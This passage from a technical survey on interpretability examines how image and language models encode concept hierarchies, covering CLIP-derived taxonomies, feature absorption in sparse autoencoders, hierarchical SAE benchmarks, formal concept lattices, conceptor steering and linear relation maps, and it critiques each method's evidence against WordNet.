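These figures are for the prompt "a photo of a dog". With the bare class name, ResNet-50 reached 70% without a tree and only 46% with one. Its tree first separated vehicles from everything else and then split objects by whether they were "meat". So the wording of the prompt can change the extracted hierarchy a good deal even when the network stays the same. Keser and colleagues also picked the distance measure and merging rule that worked best and did not cross-validate, so the 92% is probably a little too high.

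It is also unclear what we can conclude about the hierarchy from the 92%. It shows that the tree is compatible with the way CLIP sorts images into ten classes. A tree that put airplanes with birds, because both appear against the sky, could do as well if the images followed the same pattern. Keser and colleagues judged the groups by eye and found that the more accurate trees also looked more sensible. They did not score the trees link by link against WordNet.

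### What the drop to 52% measures

The experiment with outside names was meant to test whether CLIP agrees with a given ontology. Keser and colleagues took a ready-made tree for CIFAR-10 from earlier work on decision trees and neural networks, and labelled its inner nodes with the closest WordNet superclass or with GPT-4's suggestion. Each class's prompt then listed its superclasses from the top down, as in "animal, pet, cat". They reasoned that the extra words would not lower accuracy if CLIP's representation agreed with the ontology, but accuracy for ViT-L/14 fell from 95% to 52%.

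Keser and colleagues found that CLIP mostly misclassified the classes whose prompts contained technical terms, such as "non-mammalian vertebrate". They conclude that CLIP's knowledge is inconsistent with those parts of the ontologies or does not include them. That may be right, but unusual prompts would produce the same result. OpenAI trained CLIP on captions from the web, which rarely list the superclasses of what a picture shows. Adding superclasses also makes the prompts for related classes more alike, so the one word that distinguishes two classes has less influence on the vector. Accuracy could drop for this reason even if CLIP represented every is-a link perfectly.

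A useful control would run the same prompts with the network's own superclass names instead of WordNet's. Keser and colleagues report 92% for this control on ViT-L/14 and take this to show that extra context is harmless when it fits the model. However, the control's figures for the three versions of CLIP, 67%, 85% and 92%, are identical to those for the extracted tree, so they appear to be the same measurement reported twice. If so, nobody has yet measured how a list of superclasses affects CLIP when the names fit the model.

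It would be easy to run other controls, such as adding the same number of irrelevant words or putting the superclass into an ordinary sentence ("a photo of a frog, a kind of amphibian"). A more direct test would leave out the class name and check whether pictures of frogs are more similar to "a photo of an amphibian" than to "a photo of a mammal". Until someone runs such controls, the 52% is weak evidence of missing knowledge. It is also weak evidence about WordNet, which supplied the names on the tree but not its shape. People need a term like "non-mammalian vertebrate" mainly to name a group in a tree that puts birds and frogs together.

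### Taxonomies from image classifiers

CLIP's text network can turn names into vectors, but an ordinary image classifier has only a list of output classes. *Semantic Interpretability of Convolutional Neural Networks by Taxonomy Extraction*, an earlier paper by Horta, Sobczyk and colleagues, therefore derives vectors from correlations between neurons. The method runs a test set through the network and builds a graph connecting any two neurons whose activations have a rank correlation above 0.3. Standard algorithms then give every neuron in the graph a vector that reflects its connections. Clustering the vectors of the output-class neurons produces a tree of the classes.

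WordNet supplies the names. For a cluster C and a WordNet category t, the fit is

F(C, t) = 2 × (classes of t in C) / (classes in C + classes of t)

If a cluster has five classes, four of them dogs, and the data include six dog classes in total, "dog" scores 8/11, or 0.73. The program assigns names to get the best total fit and deletes clusters left without a name. Because the names come from WordNet's membership lists, this method can't produce an odd name like "meat". It tests how the network groups classes but can't show which concept, if any, the network represents at an inner node.

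Unlike Keser and colleagues, Horta and colleagues score the tree against WordNet, using two measures. The direct score counts only immediate WordNet links. A tree that places German shepherds right under "dog" gets no credit for that link, because WordNet has "shepherd dog" in between. The transitive score counts any link that follows from a chain of WordNet links, so it includes this one. The transitive score is fairer for most purposes, because a link that skips a category is still correct.

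The networks' class similarities agreed moderately with WordNet's. Horta and colleagues compared the cosine between two classes' vectors with how close the classes are in WordNet. The rank correlation was between 0.43 and 0.61 for networks trained on ImageNet, and between 0.09 and 0.36 for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. The 0.61 came from a network with extra outputs that was also trained on the broader categories. Such networks also had better transitive scores than ordinary ones. This is useful to an engineer who wants a network to follow an ontology, but it doesn't show that networks find the ontology by themselves. A network with random weights is a more relevant comparison for that question. It scored lowest on CIFAR-100, so at least some of the agreement comes from training on the classes alone.

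These methods all use similarity or correlation, without changing anything in the network. *OCCAM* (Russo, Giordano and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the image. A vision-language model lists the concepts in an image, a segmentation model marks the pixels of each, and an inpainting model removes them one at a time and fills the gap. *OCCAM* measures each concept's effect as the resulting drop in the classifier's confidence. Removing the most important concept lowered a ResNet-50's confidence by 94% on average. With ViT-L/14, removing a single influential concept reduced accuracy from 76% to 26%.

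Russo and colleagues store every result in OWL, a standard ontology language based on description logic, and call the outcome an ontology of the classifier. It links images, classes, concepts and pieces of evidence, but has no is-a tree of the concepts. The method could hardly produce one. For the class "macaw", the concepts "parrot", "avian", "tropical bird" and "macaw" all have very large effects, while "beak" and "eye" have small ones. But the first four all name the same animal in the image, so deleting it removes the same pixels each time and can't show which concept is broader. OCCAM also doesn't use activations, because it was designed for classifiers whose internals are inaccessible. Russo and colleagues also ran an automated reasoner over the graph, but it checks whether the records are well formed, not whether the classifier's concepts are consistent. OCCAM is most useful here as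 a follow-up test, for example to find out whether a classifier that groups cats with dogs depends on the sofa.

### Absorption

All these trees start from a list of classes that someone chose, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not need one. From a layer's activation it computes a large set of features, most of them zero, and it rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of the features' vectors. Each feature has an encoder, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which is the vector it contributes to the sum. If one feature were active on dogs and another on all animals, a researcher could find the is-a link in the data by checking whether the animal feature is active whenever the dog feature is.

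SAE training tends to destroy this pattern. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) calls the effect feature absorption, and a small example shows how it arises. Suppose the direction for "animal" is (1, 0) and the additional direction for "dog" is (0, 1). Most animals then have the activation (1, 0), and dogs have (1, 1). A natural SAE would have an "animal" feature with the vector (1, 0) and a "dog" feature with the vector (0, 1). For a dog, both features are active with strength 1, and they sum to the correct activation, (1, 1).

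But training also penalizes activity, usually by the total strength of the active features or by their number. The penalty is lower if the decoder vector of "dog" is (1, 1)/√2, which has length 1. A dog then needs only that feature, with strength √2 ≈ 1.41 instead of a total of 2, and the reconstruction is still perfect. This requires the "animal" feature to be inactive on dogs, which an encoder with weights (1, −1) achieves. Its output is 1 for other animals and 1 − 1 = 0 for dogs, so the feature that looks like "animal" now means "animal but not dog".

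In a test of "every dog is an animal" on these features, every dog would be a counterexample. But the network's activation for a dog is still (1, 1), with the animal direction fully present, and a linear probe would easily find it. The absorbed decoder vector also fits Park and colleagues' account, in which a child's vector is its parent's plus a perpendicular refinement.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with four features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only alongside a second, broader feature, the broader feature's latent did not activate in those cases, and the narrower feature's latent included the broader feature's direction. They also proved that absorption lowers the training loss in this setting.

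The test on a real model used spelling, because the right answer is known for every word. Being the word "short" implies starting with S, just as being a dog implies being an animal. In an SAE for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, feature 6510 is active on most words that start with S, but not on "short". Feature 1085, which responds to forms of the word "short", is active instead. Its cosine with a probe for "starts with S" is 0.12, about a fifth of feature 6510's, but it activates about five times as strongly, so it adds roughly the same amount of the probe's direction.

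Chanin and colleagues then showed that the model uses this hidden contribution. Switching off feature 1085 hurt the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than switching off any other feature. When they removed the S direction from feature 1085 and switched off only the rest, the effect disappeared.

They found absorption in all of the hundreds of SAEs they tested, and more of it in SAEs with more features or stricter sparsity. The count is probably too low, because it includes only cases in which the main features don't activate at all and one other feature clearly activates in their place. No SAE detected first letters as well as a linear probe did. In a comparison with an ontology, a missing link between two SAE features is therefore poor evidence that the network lacks the link.

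### A hierarchy built into the autoencoder

One response is to design the hierarchy in. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, attach a small SAE to each feature of an ordinary one. Two of the four researchers, Park and Veitch, also worked on the geometry of WordNet categories, and the design follows that theory, with "dog" as a parent, for example, and "corgi" as one of its refinements. The reconstruction of an activation x is

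x̂ = sum over active parents j of (zⱼdⱼ + rⱼ(x))

where dⱼ is the parent's vector, zⱼ its strength, and rⱼ(x) the refinement from its own small SAE. This small SAE has 16 or 64 features, works in a space of only 4 or 8 dimensions, and keeps at most one feature active. It runs only if the parent is active, which also makes the whole system cheap to compute.

"Corgi" can then never be active without "dog". The design guarantees this whether or not the features mean anything, so it isn't evidence that they do. Muchane and colleagues trained the system on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2-2B, collected by running the model on Wikipedia articles in many languages. It reconstructed activations better than an ordinary SAE with the same number of top-level features and showed less absorption on the first-letter test. It also had less duplication across languages. For the last token of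 an English text and of its French translation, the eight strongest features differed by 8.4 on a scale from 0 to 16, compared with 9.8 for the ordinary SAE.

Only some of the links are is-a links. Muchane and colleagues found "what", "where" and "who" under a "question word" feature, and these are kinds of question word. But a "marriage" feature has "divorce" and "engagement" below it, and a "Bay Area" feature has Stanford, which is in the Bay Area but not a kind of it. An ontology would use different relations for these. The design also allows only two levels and one parent per child, so a feature for corgis can't sit under both "dog" and "pet". The examples show only places where the lower features are strongly active, and the researchers did not compare the links with WordNet or any other ontology.

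### Seven requirements for a feature hierarchy

Until recently, every group that proposed a hierarchical SAE tested it in its own way. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven requirements and a score for each. Most of the requirements concern a link from a broad parent feature to a narrow child feature.

| Requirement | How they measure it |
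|---|---|
| Each feature has a clear meaning | average similarity of the images on which it is active, weighted by strength |
| Children are more specific than parents | share of links in which the child's images are more alike than the parent's |
| Siblings resemble each other | average cosine between the typical images of a parent's children |
| An active child implies an active parent | how often the parent is active when the child is |
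| The parent is at least as strong as the child | how often this holds when both are active |
| An active parent usually has an active child | how often at least one child is active when the parent is |
| Parent and child rise together | rank correlation between the parent's strength and that of its strongest child |

The fourth requirement is the closest to an ontology's definition of is-a. The last detects a milder form of absorption, in which a strong child weakens its parent without turning it off. All of the scores can be computed without an ontology. To check them, Grandien and colleagues applied the first three to the class hierarchy of ImageNet, which is based on WordNet. The child's images were more alike than the parent's in 94% of the links, so the specificity score works well on a good hierarchy.

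Grandien and colleagues trained six types of SAE on image vectors from CLIP, each with about 6,140 features. Five of the six have no explicit hierarchy, so the researchers built one from the activations on 500,000 images. They linked a parent feature to a child feature if the parent was active in at least 90% of the cases where the child was active, weighted by how strongly the child was active. They then removed very small groups, features with hundreds of children, and links that a longer path made redundant.

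Unlike an axiom, the 90% rule allows exceptions, and these can add up across links. Suppose "egg" is active on 100 images and "chicken" on 90 of them, while "chicken" is active on 1,000 images in total and "bird" on 900 of those. Both links meet the rule. But the 100 chicken images without "bird" may include all 90 images where "egg" and "chicken" are both active. "Egg" and "bird" may then never be active together, even though the graph has a path between them.

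The resulting hierarchies were mostly shallow:

| Type of SAE | Features in the hierarchy | Features on the third level or below |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (TopK) | 2,120 | 80 |
| EWG | 974 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested feature sets | 1,012 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 1,147 |
| Muchane and colleagues' design | 6,137 | 0 |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 |

A Matryoshka SAE reconstructs each activation several times. One version uses a small set of features first and then larger sets that contain it. The other uses the 64 most active features, then the 128 most active, and so on. Only the second version produced many features below the second level of the hierarchy. WordNet, by comparison, has seven links between dog and animal. Some of the second version's extra depth is repetition, since about 1,700 of its features each have a sibling that is active with them on more than half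 of the images where either is active.

A third of the ordinary SAE's features fit into a hierarchy, where children were mostly more specific than their parents and siblings were similar. It did worse on the requirements about activity. Children were seldom active at the same time as their parents, and the strengths of parents and children were largely inconsistent. The Matryoshka SAEs did better on these requirements, but every type of SAE still showed the milder form of absorption, with a substantial number of parents whose activity fell as their children's rose. The pattern was much the same for DINOv2, an image network trained without text, and for Google's Gemma-4, so Grandien and colleagues attribute these problems to how SAEs are trained and not to the networks.

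Muchane and colleagues' design scored close to zero for specificity, where chance would give 0.5. By this measure, the child features were more abstract than their parents. Grandien and colleagues found that this was because many child features had no recognizable meaning, and the measure counts a feature that is active on a random mixture of images as very abstract. One parent, for example, responded to kitchens and living rooms, while its children responded to nothing in particular.

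This result may not contradict the earlier paper, because the two tests differ a lot. Muchane and colleagues used text and up to 16,000 parents, whereas Grandien and colleagues used images and only 361 parents, with 16 children each. The comparison with the other SAEs is also uneven, because their hierarchies include only features that passed the 90% rule and the clean-up, while this design had to enter all of its features. Still, the result suggests that forcing child features to fit under their parents doesn't give the children a meaning.

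### What a mismatch means

When an extracted hierarchy disagrees with WordNet, the network may be wrong, the ontology may be wrong or unsuited to the purpose, or the extraction may be faulty. Keser and colleagues expect a mismatch to reflect a poor solution in the network more often than an interesting alternative. The evidence so far gives reason to suspect the extraction first. Changing the prompt raised the accuracy of an extracted tree from 46% to 67%, absorption hides links that a probe can find, and clustering produces a tree from any set of vectors, including random ones.

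A good first step is to repeat the extraction with other prompts, another clustering rule and a retrained SAE, and to do the same with an untrained network. A disagreement that appears under only one setting is not worth explaining. Next, one can test the disputed axiom directly, without the tree. For example, if the tree separates dogs from the other mammals, one can train a probe for "mammal" without any dogs and check whether it is active on dogs. If it is, the network represents the link and the tree missed it.

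The names given to features need to be checked as carefully as the groups they form. Grandien and colleagues found a "birds" feature in the Matryoshka hierarchy with nested sparsity, and its children include angels. WordNet classes an angel as a spiritual being, so by its standards this is clearly an error. But the feature may respond to wings and feathers, in which case the grouping is accurate and the name "birds" is wrong. Testing the feature on pictures of bats, airplanes and feathered hats would help to decide between these explanations.

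The same SAE has a "pool" feature with swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards below it. This grouping probably comes from CLIP itself, because the three look quite different and share mainly an English word. WordNet separates the senses. Looking for the same group in DINOv2, which was trained without captions, would test this explanation. If the group is absent there, the mismatch reflects a real confusion in CLIP's representation, which could affect a search for photographs of pools, for example. A grouping by background is the same kind of fault, and removing the background from the pictures, as OCCAM can do, would show whether the network's decisions depend on it.

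In other cases the network's hierarchy and WordNet's differ without either being wrong. "Egg" under "chicken" is a sensible association but a false is-a link, so it conflicts with WordNet only if one reads every link as is-a. ConceptNet, which has many loosely defined relations, would suit such a hierarchy better. WordNet also gives some concepts more than one parent. For example, a dog is both a canine and a domestic animal. A clustering tree allows each concept only one parent, so it will differ from WordNet on dogs whatever the network has learned. If a network groups dogs with cats and horses and apart from wolves, its hierarchy matches the domestic animal link instead of the canine one, and a zoologist and a veterinarian might disagree about whether that needs correcting.

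## A concept as a region: and, or, and inclusion

In WordNet, dog has two parents, canine and domestic animal. Regions of activation space can represent both is-a links because they can overlap, unlike the branches of a clustering tree. If one region contains the activations for canines and another contains those for domestic animals, the activations for dogs belong in the overlap.

Containment also has two properties that cosine similarity lacks. If the dog region lies inside the mammal region, the mammal region can't lie inside the dog region unless the two are identical. And if the mammal region lies inside the animal region, so does the dog region, and the same holds for longer chains. *Word Representations via Gaussian Embedding* (2014) replaced each word's point with a soft region to make such one-way comparisons possible. Other researchers train boxes or cones to satisfy an ontology's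 axioms. The work in this section mostly looks for regions in models not trained on an ontology.

The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors proposed that the regions for concepts should be convex, meaning that each contains every point on the line between any two of its points. If two shades are both red, every shade between them is red too. According to *The Conceptual VAE* (2022), which defines the idea formally, Gärdenfors based it on experimental evidence, including how people divide up colors, and on how easy convex regions are to learn. Convex regions suit "and", because the overlap of two convex regions is always convex, but they don't suit "or". If "cold" means below 10 degrees and "hot" means above 30, any convex region that covers "cold or hot" also covers everything in between.

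### Formal concept analysis

In 1981 the mathematician Rudolf Wille introduced formal concept analysis, a way of deriving a hierarchy of concepts from a table of objects and their attributes. This small table follows an example in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*:

| | flies | hunts | swims |
|---|---|---|---|
| dove | × | | |
| eagle | × | × | |
| wolf | | × | |
| snake | | × | × |
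| frog | | | × |
| fish | | | × |

A formal concept is a set of objects together with a set of attributes, where each set determines the other. The attributes are all those that the objects share, and the objects are all those that have the attributes. To find a concept, one can start with any animals, such as the wolf and the snake. They share only "hunts". The eagle hunts too, so the concept consists of the eagle, the wolf and the snake with the attribute "hunts". Doing this for every set of animals gives seven concepts:

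```
                     (no attribute)
                    all six animals
            /              |               \
         flies           hunts            swims
      dove, eagle  eagle, wolf, snake  snake, frog, fish
             \         /       \          /
           flies + hunts     hunts + swims
               eagle             snake
                    \           /
                flies + hunts + swims
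                      (no animal)
```

Concepts higher up have more animals and fewer attributes, so a program can read the is-a relation from either set. The diagram is a lattice, so any two concepts have a meet (the broadest concept below both) and a join (the narrowest concept above both). The meet of "flies" and "hunts" contains the animals that do both, here only the eagle. The join of the eagle's concept and the snake's keeps the one attribute they share, "hunts", so it also contains the wolf, which is neither an eagle nor a snake. A join is therefore usually broader than "or", and is like WordNet's lowest shared hypernym.

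The lattice also depends on which objects are in the table. None of the six animals both flies and swims, so the rule "whatever flies and swims also hunts" has no counterexample here. Adding a duck would refute the rule and create an eighth concept.

### From directions to half-spaces

Bo Xiong, who wrote *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, proposes that language models contain lattices of this kind. Each attribute m has a direction d(m) and a threshold τ(m), and an object with vector v has the attribute if v · d(m) ≥ τ(m). The vectors that satisfy this condition form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. A concept with a set of attributes Y is the intersection of their half-spaces:

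R(Y) = all v such that v · d(m) ≥ τ(m) for every m in Y

"Bird" might require flying, having feathers and laying eggs, while "bird of prey" also requires hunting. An extra condition can only shrink the region, so the region for birds of prey lies inside the region for birds. Park and colleagues define a concept by the words that fall under it. Xiong defines it by its attributes, which makes inclusion and "and" easy to state.

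If no direction is a linear combination of the others, subtracting one fixed vector from every vector makes all the thresholds 0. For example, if flying means that the first coordinate is at least 1 and hunting means that the second is at least 2, subtracting (1, 2) makes both thresholds 0. But when the directions are independent, every combination of attributes occurs somewhere in the space, including flying without wings. The regions then can't guarantee an axiom such as "every animal that flies has wings", which holds only if no animal's vector lies in the region for flying without wings.

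Xiong proves that directions and thresholds always yield a complete lattice. The proof uses the directions and thresholds to fill in a table of objects and attributes, then applies formal concept analysis, which turns any such table into a lattice. Random directions would also produce a lattice, so the theorem is not evidence that language models organize concepts this way. Evidence has to come from how well the table matches the facts and how well the resulting order matches WordNet.

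### Soft inclusion, worked by hand

Real vectors rarely separate cleanly, so Xiong replaces the hard regions with profiles. A concept's profile π lists the average dot product of its vectors with each attribute's direction, and Xiong scales it to length 1. The score for "every A is a B" is

Inclusion(A ⊑ B) = Σ φ(π_B(m)) σ(π_A(m)) / Σ φ(π_B(m))

where both sums run over all attributes, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and φ(x) = ln(1 + e^x). The σ term measures how well A satisfies an attribute, and the φ term gives more weight to attributes that are strong in B.

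Suppose the only attributes are "flies" and "hunts", the profile of bird is (1, 0) and that of eagle is (0.8, 0.6). Then

Inclusion(eagle ⊑ bird) = (1.313 × 0.690 + 0.693 × 0.646) / (1.313 + 0.693) = 0.67

The reverse, Inclusion(bird ⊑ eagle), is 0.62, so the direction is correct. However, Inclusion(bird ⊑ bird) is only 0.65, which is lower than Inclusion(eagle ⊑ bird), even though every region fully contains itself.

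With a realistic number of attributes the formula becomes simpler. A profile of length 1 with 100 attributes has entries of around 0.1, and for such small numbers σ(x) is close to 1/2 + x/4 and φ(x) is close to ln 2 + x/2. Substituting these gives approximately

Inclusion(A ⊑ B) ≈ 1/2 + [S_A + 0.72 (π_A · π_B − S_A S_B / n)] / 4n

where n is the number of attributes and S is the sum of a profile's entries. The part multiplied by 0.72 is a measure of similarity, and it stays the same if A and B change places. Only S_A depends on the order. The score thus combines a symmetric similarity with one number for each concept, which says roughly how many attributes the concept has.

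This is a sensible heuristic, because narrower concepts tend to have more attributes. But the score doesn't measure containment, and putting a threshold on it doesn't guarantee transitivity. When a program looks for the best parent of "dog", S_A is the same for every candidate, so the ranking depends only on similarity and has the same problems as cosine.

### Results on five parts of WordNet

Xiong tested the proposal on WordNet's concepts for animals, plants, food, events and cognition. WordNet doesn't list attributes such as "has fur", so Xiong used the language model GPT-4o to generate them and to label which concepts have which, producing about 2.7 million yes-or-no labels. Each concept's representation was the average of a model's final-layer activations for its synonyms. Xiong found each attribute's direction with a form of linear discriminant analysis and set the threshold halfway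 between the average projections of the concepts with and without the attribute.

The table shows the range across three models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. The last column is for a simpler method based on averages.

| Domain | Concepts | Attributes | Attribute F1 | Is-a F1 | Is-a F1, averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 7,342 | 100 | 81.8–83.2 | 72.1–77.1 | 63.4–66.7 |
| Plants | 7,704 | 145 | 81.7–83.2 | 57.1–71.4 | 60.5–63.8 |
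| Food | 2,506 | 184 | 78.2–80.1 | 62.0–75.6 | 50.6–55.7 |
| Events | 1,009 | 60 | 69.7–71.5 | 61.8–68.3 | 55.0–59.1 |
| Cognition | 2,802 | 107 | 74.1–75.4 | 61.1–69.6 | 52.6–56.8 |

For attributes, the averages scored between 50 and 68 and random directions between 45 and 50. The is-a scores are less impressive. In the food test, a random baseline had a precision of 25%, a recall of 50% and an F1 of 33.3%. A program that always gives the same answer gets these figures if half the proposed links are true and the scores are averaged over the two possible answers. In that case, tossing a coin would score about 50, and Mistral's 57.1 for plants is only slightly better than chance. Averages scored higher with the same model, at 60.5, although Xiong writes that the method beat the baselines in every domain.

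Results were better for physical domains than for abstract ones, especially on attributes. Xiong suggests that physical concepts depend on attributes people can perceive, while abstract ones depend more on the situation. The gap may also arise because GPT-4o's labels are less reliable for abstract concepts, since it is harder to say what attributes a decision has than whether a trout has fins. The number of examples doesn't explain the gap, because cognition has more concepts than food. Among Llama 3 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, the larger ones did a little better on physical domains and much better on abstract ones.

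### What the scores are evidence of

The attribute scores measure agreement with GPT-4o, and Xiong reports no human check of its labels. The four models probably learned from similar text and may share mistakes. Xiong also asked GPT-4o for attributes that help classify the concepts in each domain, so the table may already contain much of the taxonomy. A simple control would be to predict the is-a links from GPT-4o's table alone. If that also scored about 75, the activations would add little.

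It is also unclear how much of the attribute score would carry over to new concepts. The paper mentions a training set but doesn't describe how it was separated from the test data. This matters because a linear classifier in 4,096 dimensions can fit almost any labelling of 1,009 events perfectly. The score of about 70 for events suggests that either separate test data or the correction Xiong used for small samples prevented such overfitting. Repeating the analysis with shuffled labels would show how much overfitting remains.

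How to interpret the is-a scores depends on which false links the test included, and the paper doesn't specify them. If they were random pairs, similarity alone would distinguish many true links from false ones, since "dog" is much more like "canine" than like "trout". Reversed links would be a harder test. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) tests reversed links with a probe on prompts such as "The word animal relates to dog". If a model represents the direction of the relation, the probe should work equally well when the two words are swapped and the correct answer changes accordingly.

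*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* controls for similarity differently, by comparing each mathematical concept and its ancestor only with unrelated pairs at the same distance. It tests whether texts about the narrower concept score higher on the ancestor's vector. The AUC, the probability that a true pair ranks above a false one, was between 0.49 and 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. A test of the relation's direction gave 0.54 to 0.59, also consistent with chance. The paper used concept vectors rather than attribute profiles, so the result doesn't refute Xiong's, but it shows that little evidence of inclusion can remain once distance is held constant.

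Ordinary word statistics are another possible explanation. Nava and Wyart found much of WordNet's tree in vectors based on which words occur near each other. Xiong's tests don't include such vectors as a baseline, so it is unclear whether a language model's activations do better than word2vec's vectors.

### Minimum and maximum

For the meet and the join, Xiong gives these formulas:

π_(A∧B)(m) = min(π_A(m), π_B(m))

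π_(A∨B)(m) = max(π_A(m), π_B(m))

The formulas for the meet and join contradict the paper's definition, by which the meet pools the attributes of both concepts. With the attributes "flies" and "hunts" again, and leaving out the scaling, bird is (1, 0) and predator is (0, 1). Something that is both should fly and hunt, so its profile should be (1, 1), which is the maximum. The minimum is (0, 0), which requires neither attribute and so fits any animal. In the proof of the lattice theorem, the join keeps only shared attributes, which corresponds to the minimum. The two formulas therefore appear to be swapped.

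In fuzzy logic, the minimum is the usual rule for "and" when the numbers measure how far an object belongs to each concept. If something is a bird to degree 0.9 and a predator to degree 0.4, it is both to degree 0.4. A profile instead lists what a concept requires, and a combination of two concepts must meet the requirements of both. This difference may explain the mistake.

The published examples mostly have the right level of generality, so the program may not follow the printed formulas. For dog and wolf, the join gives "predator", "animal" and "canine", and the meet gives "dog", "hound", "puppy" and "terrier", although terriers are not wolves. For horse and zebra, the meet gives "horse", "pony", "stallion" and "mare", although apart from hybrids no animal is both a horse and a zebra. Both meet lists look like the nearest neighbors of the first word, and using them as the meaning of "and"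 in an ontology would wrongly classify ponies as zebras.

Xiong also tested the method quantitatively by sampling 200 pairs of concepts per domain, each with a shared descendant and a shared ancestor, and measuring how high the method ranked WordNet's own meet and join. It did better than similarity to the average of the two concepts' vectors. However, WordNet has few pairs whose meet is a third concept. The animal data have 7,342 concepts and 7,473 hypernym links, only 132 more than a tree of that size would have. In a tree, two concepts share a descendant only if one of them is above the other. Mammal is above dog, for example, so "mammal and dog" just means "dog". Most of the sampled pairs were probably of this kind. A better test would use only pairs whose meet is a third concept, such as canine and domestic animal.

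### Sparse autoencoder features as attributes

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies formal concept analysis to SAE features, using attributes determined by the model's activations rather than by GPT-4o. In a common type of SAE, each feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so the inputs that activate several features at once lie in an intersection of half-spaces, the same kind of region as Xiong's.

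Zhang and colleagues prove when such an intersection can isolate a concept exactly. Roughly, no non-member may lie in the convex hull of the members, the smallest convex region containing them all. Enough well-chosen half-spaces can then exclude every non-member. In one experiment on photographs, a single feature detected tench, a kind of fish, with an F1 of 0.446, and requiring five features at once raised the F1 to 0.768.

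The condition fails for a concept whose region has a hole in it. Suppose dogs lie at 1 on a line and other animals lie at 0 and 2. Any convex region that includes the other animals also includes the dogs, so no intersection of half-spaces can represent "animal but not dog".

Experiments with SAEs for Gemma-2-2B gave a similar result. For pairs of features A and B, a description fitted 31% of the overlaps well, but only 1% to 4% of the "A but not B" regions. For example, a feature for forms of "add" and one for verbs about sorting overlapped on "add", "insert" and "delete". Other overlaps had no recognizable meaning, even though the two features were active together far more often than by chance.

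Inclusion did much worse. Zhang and colleagues used the first-letter task from Chanin and colleagues' study of absorption. In this task, the words that start with "st", for example, form a group inside those that start with "s". They represented each group by the least frequently active feature that was active on at least 70% of the group. Of 58,104 nested pairs of groups, only 0.8% had features whose regions were strictly nested in the same way. In 39% of the pairs, both groups had the same feature, and in 29% neither region was inside the other. For instance, the group "tw" ended up under "w" instead of "t". The problem extends beyond spelling, since features for weekdays often lay outside the feature for time.

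The result is less negative when starting from the features instead of the human labels. For each feature, Zhang and colleagues looked for the smallest other feature that was active on at least 70% of the same tokens. When this broader feature was active on less than 1% of all tokens, 70% of the pairs were is-a links, such as Reuters and CNN under news media. But for 87% of features, the broader feature was active on 1% or more of all tokens. SAE features therefore contain some is-a links, but too few to recover a taxonomy.

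Some apparent links may come from the SAE itself. In an artificial dataset with no parent or child concepts, the SAEs still produced a hierarchy. Regions for concepts near the center covered 92% to 95% of their outer neighbors, while the outer regions covered 70% to 73% of the inner ones.

A lattice can also guide training. *Formal Concept Lattices are Good Semantic Scaffolds for Concept-Based Learning* (2026) uses different levels of a lattice to supervise different layers of a network, so any match between the levels and the layers is partly a result of that training.

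### A causal test of "and"

None of these experiments changes activations to see whether the model uses an intersection. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) run such a test in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, with subspaces instead of half-spaces. A subspace consists of all combinations of a few directions, such as a line or a plane through the origin. *Native Hierarchical and Compositional Representations with Subspace Embeddings* (2025) represents "and" by the intersection of two subspaces and "or" by their linear sum, which contains every combination of their vectors. The sum of two different lines is a plane, so this "or" is again much broader than the logical one.

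A conceptor is a soft version of a subspace. It is a matrix that keeps a share of the activation along each direction, and the share is larger where the concept's examples vary more. If two conceptors have the same main directions and keep shares a and b of one of them, their "and" keeps

1 / (1/a + 1/b − 1)

For shares of 0.8 and 0.5, this is 0.44. If either share is close to 0, so is the result.

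Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues made each conceptor from 100 pairs of contrasting sentences and used it to filter the activations of Gemma-2-2B-IT. The model answered 300 multiple-choice questions for each pair of concepts. Each question had one option that fitted both concepts, two that fitted only one, and one that fitted neither. When the conceptors for abortion and LGBTQ rights were combined with "and", the average probability of the option that fitted both rose from 0.29 to 0.34. For political leaning and sentiment, it rose from 0.26 to 0.32, though the model did not choose that option more often.

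The researchers conclude that "and" works better for related concepts because their conceptors share more directions. The overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.50 for the first pair and 0.19 for the second. But the probability of the joint option rose slightly more for the second pair. Both increases are small, and the figures come from the best settings found for each method, so they are weak evidence that the model can combine concepts with "and".

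The meaning of the shared directions is also uncertain. A follow-up with five models, *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026), cautions that a conceptor's extra directions may reflect a text's topic or wording. In both studies, sentiment overlapped more with depression than with political leaning. This makes sense because depressed language is often negative, but two concepts can be related in this way without falling under a common concept.

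Conceptors are also limited as a grounding for an ontology because they do not distinguish opposites. A subspace that contains a vector also contains its opposite, and the researchers deliberately built each conceptor from both ends of a contrast. The sentiment conceptor therefore covers both "This film is wonderful" and "This film is awful". Conceptors can make a model's answers more emotional or more political, but deciding whether a particular review is positive still requires a direction and a threshold.

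## Relations between things: linear maps and binding

Directions and regions stand for concepts, which apply to one thing at a time. Most statements in ConceptNet, SUMO and Cyc relate two or more things: a dog has a nose, Tokyo is part of Japan, one animal bites another. A language model can draw such facts from its weights or from the text it is processing. Training stores some facts in the weights, so the model can complete "The capital of Italy is" without other context. Others appear only in the text, such as who bit whom in a story. Researchers have studied the stored facts mainly with linear maps. For facts in the text, they have looked for the mechanism that ties each name to the right description.

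### A stored relation as a linear map

In 2001, Alberto Paccanaro and Geoffrey Hinton proposed representing each relation as a matrix that turns the subject's vector into the object's. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) looked for such matrices in language models not trained to have them.

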